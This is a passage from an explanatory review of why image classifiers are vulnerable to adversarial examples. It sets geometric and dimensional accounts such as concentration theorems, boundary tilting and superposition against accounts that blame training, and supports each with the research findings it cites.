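The most direct evidence that dimension matters in trained networks comes from 2026 experiments by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. They trained 192 networks on photographs of seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures, which the networks had to classify by generator. Each network saw images at only one resolution, which ranged from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels across the networks. They then measured the mean squared change per input value needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

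Between the lowest and highest resolutions, this change fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for AI-generated pictures, even for the most robust network at each resolution. So for food, the typical change per value fell from about 4.5 to 1.9 of the 255 brightness steps. The pattern was similar for ordinary networks, adversarially trained networks and networks that cleaned up their inputs first.

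Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also extended Shafahi and colleagues' theorem to targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class. Under similar assumptions, the extra change needed to reach a chosen class becomes negligible as the dimension grows. The experiments partly supported this. For pictures of seeds, targeted attacks needed 3.8 times the mean squared change of untargeted ones at the lowest resolution and 2.3 times at the highest. For AI-generated pictures, the ratio rose slightly, from 3.5 to 3.9.

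These results show that classifiers for higher-resolution images are more vulnerable in practice, but not that the loss of robustness is unavoidable. A classifier for 256 × 256 images could average each 4 × 4 block of pixels and pass the result to a 64 × 64 network. Averaging can't increase the mean squared change, so fooling this combination would take at least as large a change as fooling the small network. Yet the most robust 256 × 256 networks in the experiments tolerated 4 to 11 times less change than the most robust 64 × 64 ones.

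Averaging would remove fine detail that probably helps accuracy, since the low-resolution networks were usually less accurate on unaltered images. Reliance on non-robust features may therefore also explain the effect of resolution, although the experiments did not test this.

### Whether photographs meet the assumptions

The concentration theorems apply to photographs only if photographs are spread out widely enough, and measurements suggest they are not. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated each class's volume by fitting a box around its images, with sides aligned to the directions in which the images vary. For 32 × 32 pixel images of seeds, the average class filled roughly e^(−0.80 × 3,072) of the cube, even less than in the earlier example where each value used half its range. For a class that small, Shafahi and colleagues' theorem guarantees adversarial examples only if the typical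 change per value can reach about half the full brightness range. At 96 × 96 pixels, the factor of 0.80 rose to 2.91, which makes the guarantee weaker still.

These volumes are rough estimates. The box method needs more images than the datasets contain, so the researchers made at least 30,000 altered copies for each class, often from only a few hundred originals, and these copies may vary less than the class itself does. But the theorem's requirement is so far from the size of real attacks that a moderate error in the volume would not close the gap.

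Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tested the idea without estimating volumes. They searched for a region that contains a chosen share of images, such as 1%, and has as few other images as possible within the budget of it. A classifier that erred only in that region would be imperfect but fairly robust. For ℓ∞ budgets, they searched among regions that each consist of everything outside a set of boxes. They proved that the estimate approaches the true limit as the numbers of images and boxes grow together.

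On benchmarks including MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found a large gap in most settings between this limit and the performance of the best robust networks of the time, and concluded that concentration is not the only reason for adversarial examples. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) refined the estimates by searching for regions that lie on one side of a flat boundary, which is the best shape in the Gaussian case.

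Gilmer and colleagues had already found a similar gap on MNIST. They built a region that contained 1% of the digits but was an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Concentration therefore does not rule out a classifier with a similar error rate that is about five times as robust.

Mahloujifar and colleagues note that learning a classifier whose errors all fall inside such a region might be much harder than finding the region, or even infeasible. Their result rules out concentration as a sufficient explanation for the fragility of current networks, but other obstacles to robustness could remain.

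### How far apart the classes are

Theorems that cover perfect classifiers imply that most images lie close to an image with a different true label. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* found no sign of this in CIFAR-10. The closest two training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in ℓ∞, or about 54 brightness steps. An attack that changes a training image by up to 8 steps therefore leaves it at least 46 steps from every training image of another class. SVHN has the smallest gap of the four datasets, at 24 steps once three faulty examples are removed.

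This evidence is weaker than it seems. Random samples in high dimensions are almost always far apart, so a gap between sampled images doesn't prove that there is a gap between the classes. In Ding and colleagues' other example, where the label depends on the average of 3,072 values, a change of 8/255 can move almost any image into the other class. Yet among 50,000 such images, almost certainly no two are within 0.9 of each other in ℓ∞.

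Existing robust networks provide stronger evidence. The record CIFAR-10 network withstands AutoAttack on about three quarters of test images at the usual perturbation budget. Unless AutoAttack misses a great many adversarial examples, no correct theorem can show that every classifier is vulnerable on most of these images at that budget. A geometric limit could still explain some of the remaining failures.

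### What human vision shows

People are the usual example of a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Salvatore and colleagues write that networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision, at least in the sense that the perturbations that fool networks don't fool people. That qualification matters because nobody can compute the gradients of a person's brain, so attacks on people have to be made against networks and then transferred. Some of these attacks do fool people, since the usual perturbation budget is large enough to change what people see in some CIFAR-10 images.

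The theorems of Shafahi and colleagues and of Fawzi and colleagues hold for any way of assigning labels, including a person's. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if human vision withstands small changes, a smooth generator with very many independent inputs cannot accurately model natural images. Either photographs don't meet the theorems' assumptions, or people have adversarial examples that no one has found. The measurements of real images make the first possibility more likely.

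Human vision is therefore a good reason to doubt that adversarial examples are unavoidable for every classifier. But it is weaker evidence that better training alone would remove them from today's networks, because brains differ from these networks in structure as well as in what they learned from.

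## Fragile geometry that training itself produces

Training may place a decision boundary close to almost every image even when the data and the dimension of the space allow one much further away. In that case the immediate cause of adversarial examples is geometric, but a different way of training could remove it.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, offered a two-dimensional picture of how this can happen. Natural images occupy only a thin part of image space, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper. The boundary between two classes crosses the line somewhere between them and continues across the rest of the sheet. It soon leaves the data behind if it crosses at a right angle, but at a shallow angle it runs alongside the data, so a small step off the line reaches the boundary.

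Suppose an input has two values. The first is +1 or −1, depending on the class, and the second is noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. An upright boundary halfway between the classes is 1 away from a typical point. Tilting the boundary by 89° reduces that distance to about 0.017. Accuracy is essentially unchanged, because the noise would have to reach 17 standard deviations to move a point across the boundary. But an attacker can move a point across by changing the second value by only about 0.017.

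Tanay and Griffin calculated how tilting a classifier's boundary affects its accuracy on Gaussian data. If the variance in one direction is a millionth of the variance in the other, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the classifier's answers but brings the boundary about six times closer to the class averages.

This kind of fragility can occur with only two input values. High dimension does, however, make random noise much less likely to push a point across a nearby boundary.

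High dimension is not sufficient to cause adversarial examples either. Tanay and Griffin made pictures of 100 × 100 pixels in which the left half was random noise and the right half was all black or all white, depending on the class. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 pictures of each class learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to change the classification, and a person would also see that picture as halfway between the classes.

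They also enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels. At both sizes, the linear classifier's error rate was 2.7%, and fooling it on 99% of the digits took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel. This agrees with Shafahi and colleagues' proof about enlarged digits. It doesn't contradict the finding that networks for high-resolution photographs are easier to fool, because those photographs contain fine detail that enlarged digits lack.

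### Regularisation and the angle of the boundary

Tanay and Griffin then tested whether training controls the tilt. Their reference was the classifier that picks the class with the nearer average image, because its boundary is as far as possible from both averages. They trained support vector machines on the 3s and 7s with seven levels of regularisation. Strong regularisation favours small weights, even if that means misclassifying some training examples.

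The boundary was within about 4° of the reference with the strongest regularisation and about 83° from it with the weakest. If the boundary still passes midway between the average digits, the 83° tilt puts it roughly eight times closer to them. The attacks on the weakly regularised classifier were also smaller and looked more like random noise.

Test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation, so some tilt made the classifier more accurate. This fits the view that patterns with little variance can still predict the label. With weaker regularisation, training error approached zero while test error rose, and the extra tilt was mainly in directions where the digits vary little.

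The black-and-white pictures showed overfitting more clearly. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of them with pure noise, which no classifier can label reliably. A regularised classifier did not fit most of the noise pictures, and its boundary tilted by only 3°. Without regularisation, the classifier fitted all of them, but its boundary tilted by 87° and barely visible changes could fool it.

This remedy works only if the penalty on weights corresponds to distances between images in pixel space. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled the digits so that every direction had the same variance, they magnified directions in which the originals hardly varied. A regularised classifier trained on the rescaled digits had a test error of 1.5%, but a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ to the original image could fool it. Deep networks have a similar problem because their later layers operate on features, and distances between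 features can differ greatly from distances between images.

Tanay and Griffin conjectured that deep networks are fragile because they overfit through a nonlinear version of tilting. The earlier evidence on generalisation counts against overfitting as the general cause. But a boundary can tilt without overfitting, as the example with two training points and a bias showed.

### Directions that the training data leave out

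*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) studies how fragility depends on codimension, the number of input dimensions minus the dimension of the data manifold. A robust classifier has to be right throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold, and this tube extends in every input dimension even when the manifold has few.

Adversarial training only uses points in the balls of radius ε around the training examples. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that, for a fixed number of examples, the share of the tube (all points within ε of the data manifold) inside these balls shrinks to zero as the codimension grows. Suppose the manifold is a flat square with sides of length 20, and every point of the square is within a distance of 1 of one of 225 evenly spaced examples. If ε is 1, the balls fill at most 3.5% of the tube in 100 dimensions and 0.7% in 500 dimensions.

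A nearest-neighbour classifier does much better, because it extends each example's label outwards from the manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared it with an idealised form of adversarial training that guarantees correct answers only inside balls around the examples. When the two classes are parallel, flat k-dimensional sheets, the idealised method needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples as the nearest-neighbour classifier to guarantee the same robustness, which is about a thousand times as many for k = 20.

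They tested real adversarial training on two parallel squares, a distance of 2 apart, allowing perturbations of up to 1. With 450 training examples, attacks using much smaller perturbations still succeeded, and they became easier as the codimension rose. Training on 6,498 examples helped, but the network was still less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450. On this data, their theorem guarantees that the nearest-neighbour classifier withstands any perturbation of up to 0.75.

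In another experiment, the classes were two circles in the same plane, with 10, 100 or 500 unused dimensions. In each case, at least 93% of attacks on ordinarily trained networks pointed within 10° of perpendicular to the circles. So the attacks mostly used directions in which the data never vary.

These results depend on dimension, as the geometric account predicts, but extra dimensions alone do not explain the fragility. The nearest-neighbour classifier has the same unused directions around it and is not fragile on this data. Extra directions do harm when the learning method leaves the classifier's outputs along them to chance. The idealised version of adversarial training also underestimates robustness on photographs, because adversarially trained networks correctly classify most attacked test images, which lie far outside the balls around the training images.

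### Weights that training never changes

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) explains why gradient descent can leave a network sensitive in directions the training data doesn't use. Each update adds multiples of the training inputs to the first layer's weights. If an input value is zero in every training example, the weights attached to it never move from their random starting values. Likewise, if all the data lies in a linear subspace, the weights never change in any direction perpendicular to it.

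On natural inputs these leftover weights have no effect, so the training loss can't reveal them. An attacker can use them all. For a network with one hidden layer, Melamed and colleagues proved that the slope of the output in the unused directions is very likely at least

√(kℓ / 2md),

where k of the m neurons are active, and ℓ of the d input dimensions are unused. Suppose the data fill 32 of 784 dimensions and half of the neurons are active. The slope is then at least 0.49. If it stayed constant, a step of about 4 would cancel a score of 2, while an input whose values are all around 1 has a length of 28.

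They also proved that a perturbation can reverse the network's answer, which a steep slope at one point doesn't guarantee. The perturbation's direction is the same for every input. If the fraction of dimensions that are unused and the fraction of relevant neurons that are active both stay fixed, its length is at most proportional to the network's score and doesn't otherwise grow with the dimension. The proof requires many more unused directions than neurons, so with 3,072 input values it covers networks of at most eight neurons, although the result about the slope has no such limit.

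The theorems on random networks in the previous section did not show whether training removes the fragility of the starting weights. In this setting, part of the network stays random however long training lasts. The fix is simple, though, because smaller starting weights reduce the slope directly and weight decay shrinks the leftover weights a little at every step. If each step removes 0.01% of a weight, less than 1% of it remains after 50,000 steps.

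Melamed and colleagues tried smaller starting weights on MNIST digits compressed to 32 dimensions. Attacks in the unused directions then needed larger changes, and so did unrestricted attacks. Attacks confined to the 32 dimensions worked about as well as before, which the theory predicts.

For photographs, leftover weights are probably a small part of the explanation. CIFAR-10 images lie only roughly in a flat subspace. Although 216 directions account for 95% of their variance, the images also vary slightly in other directions, so training changes the corresponding weights too. Researchers also routinely train image networks with weight decay, and these networks are still fragile. Whether a similar theorem holds for curved manifolds is an open problem.

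### How much of image space a network assigns to a class

Unused directions matter far from the data too. Salvatore and colleagues examined the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class, such as "cat". They sampled this set as follows:

1. Start with an image whose pixel values are random.
2. Move the pixels in the direction that raises the probability of "cat", keeping them within the valid range.
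3. Stop when the probability exceeds 0.9.
4. Repeat from new random images, up to a million times.

They then estimated the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²),

where D is the number of input values and the λs are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. If samples vary equally in 100 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 100. The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which become almost equal in high dimensions. It needs exponentially many samples to be accurate, so for large sets it gives only a lower bound.

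| Set of inputs for one class | Input values | Participation ratio | Neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural CIFAR-10 images | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 |
| Standard WideResNet-28-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | at least 412 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

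For CLIP, the criterion was a high similarity between picture and text instead of the 0.9 probability. Photographs of full-size scenes, such as bedrooms, had a participation ratio of only about 20. The set of images that CLIP matched to a meaningless string of letters had about the same dimension as the sets for real descriptions, and samples from all these sets looked like noise.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions fills most of image space, so every image is close to it. They illustrate this with a random point and an ellipsoid in 3,072 dimensions. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from a few to 3,072, its typical distance from the point falls from about 22 to about 7. But 7 is still about four times the longest change that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows, so this model alone doesn't explain the usual attacks.

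### What the correlation with robustness proves

Salvatore and colleagues predicted that more robust networks would have lower-dimensional sets, and found this pattern across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The sets of more robust networks were also further from random images. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the lowest-dimensional sets, with participation ratios between 80 and 140, produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer.

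They concluded that networks can't become robust unless the dimension falls towards that of natural images, but their data support a weaker claim. One of their networks had 43.21% robust accuracy, yet its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. A network can therefore become much more robust while some of its sets still extend in almost every direction.

The sampling method may also produce part of the correlation. The random starting images already vary equally in all 3,072 dimensions. If a network is so fragile that a tiny change to noise makes it classify the image as a cat with high confidence, the samples stay almost the same as the starting noise and have almost the same participation ratio. In that case, the dimension and the distance from random images both partly measure how easily an attack on noise succeeds.

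Another problem is the fixed threshold of 0.9. Standard networks are often at least 95% confident on test images, while robust networks are typically 60% to 70% confident on those they classify correctly. The threshold therefore selects ordinary predictions from standard networks but unusually confident ones from robust networks, which could make the robust networks' sets look smaller. Natural photographs are also an imperfect proxy for everything people would recognise as a cat, which includes drawings and noisy pictures.

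Even if the correlation is real, it doesn't show that high dimension causes fragility, because adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robustness separately. Nobody had trained any of the 18 networks specifically to lower the dimension, so the comparison can't show whether doing so would itself make a network more robust.

All the CIFAR-10 networks took images with 3,072 values, yet the participation ratio ranged from about 250 to about 3,060 depending on the network and its training. Salvatore and colleagues emphasise that training can reduce this dimension, whereas the number of input values is fixed. Their account is geometric, but it gives no reason to think that adversarial examples are unavoidable.

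### Features that share directions

The geometry a network learns can also make its internal features interfere with each other. When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, the features' directions can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature partly activates or suppresses others.

Suppose a network has to find the largest of four numbers but can store only two. It could store the first minus the third, and the second minus the fourth. For the input (0.6, 0.5, 0, 0), it stores 0.6 and 0.5 and correctly answers "first". Raising the third number to 0.11 reduces the first stored value to 0.49, so the network answers "second", although the first number is still the largest. If most numbers are usually zero, such errors are rare on natural inputs, but an attacker can produce them.

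In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small linear networks on a task of this kind. The best attack changes each input in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with the difference between the two class directions. Projected gradient descent found nearly the same perturbations, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

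The experiments also suggest why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged the features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were strongly correlated, the networks learned almost the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

The evidence from image networks is more limited. Stevinson and colleagues passed a vision transformer's features through a narrow layer before it classified CIFAR-10 images. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted the attacks' side effects on other classes well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. Interference between classes in the last layer therefore can't be the main reason networks without such a bottleneck are fragile. Stevinson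 and colleagues accept that superposition is sufficient for fragility but not necessary.

They also found that stronger weight decay reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised this correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. They warn that regularisation could create vulnerabilities, whereas Tanay and Griffin, and Melamed and colleagues, found that penalising weights helps. The findings are compatible, since weight decay could shrink unused weights while squeezing features together. A higher correlation means that interference better predicts an attack's pattern, not that the network is easier to fool.

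*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* makes a stronger case that superposition is a major cause. In toy models with 100 features and 20 hidden units, making the features sparser increased superposition and, with one exception, vulnerability. Adversarial training reduced both. For ImageNet networks, the evidence was only indirect. Sparse autoencoders, which try to describe a layer's activity with a few features at a time, reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately than that of standard networks.

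However, the training objective could determine how much superposition occurs. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, found that adversarially trained toy models drop the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described, leaving fewer features to pack together. But *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that adversarial training increased the number of features in some networks and reduced it in others, depending on task difficulty and network capacity.

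### Measuring the boundary around real images

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, mapped the decision boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that altered the network's classification, then for the smallest such change perpendicular to the first, and so on for dozens of directions. They also tested random combinations of these directions.

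The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as Paiton and colleagues added directions. For an ordinary network, the changes became noticeable only after about 50 directions. This is further evidence against isolated pockets, and it fits Tanay and Griffin's picture of a broad boundary running alongside the data. But Paiton and colleagues looked for the directions in which the boundary was closest, so the result doesn't show that it is close in most of the 3,072 dimensions.

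The training method affected the boundary's distance and shape much more than the architecture or test accuracy did. Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and made it flatter. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks are fragile simply because they are too linear, since the more robust networks had more linear boundaries. The main comparison covered only two residual networks, so architecture might matter more among networks that differ more.

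### Predictions that still separate the accounts

Both sides can accept that ordinary networks have decision boundaries close to most images. They disagree about what should happen when researchers change the training but not the task.

Researchers can test whether the number of dimensions itself or learning is the cause by adding input dimensions that carry no information about the class. If the number of dimensions is the cause, every classifier should become easier to fool, but if learning is, only classifiers that respond to the added dimensions should. On artificial data, results from nearest-neighbour classifiers and networks with small starting weights support learning as the cause. For photographs, researchers could train high-resolution networks to ignore fine detail and see whether they become as robust as low-resolution ones.

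A second test is to lower the dimension of a network's confident regions directly, without training on attacks. If Salvatore and colleagues' hypothesis is right, the network should become more robust. If the lower dimension is only a by-product of robust training, the network might still be fragile near natural images. Researchers could test superposition the same way if they could reduce interference throughout an image network while keeping its data and objective fixed, but they don't yet have a method for doing so.

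The concentration theorems predict that robustness must eventually stop improving wherever their assumptions hold. But a long plateau could mean that researchers had reached a geometric limit or that all their methods shared the same weakness.
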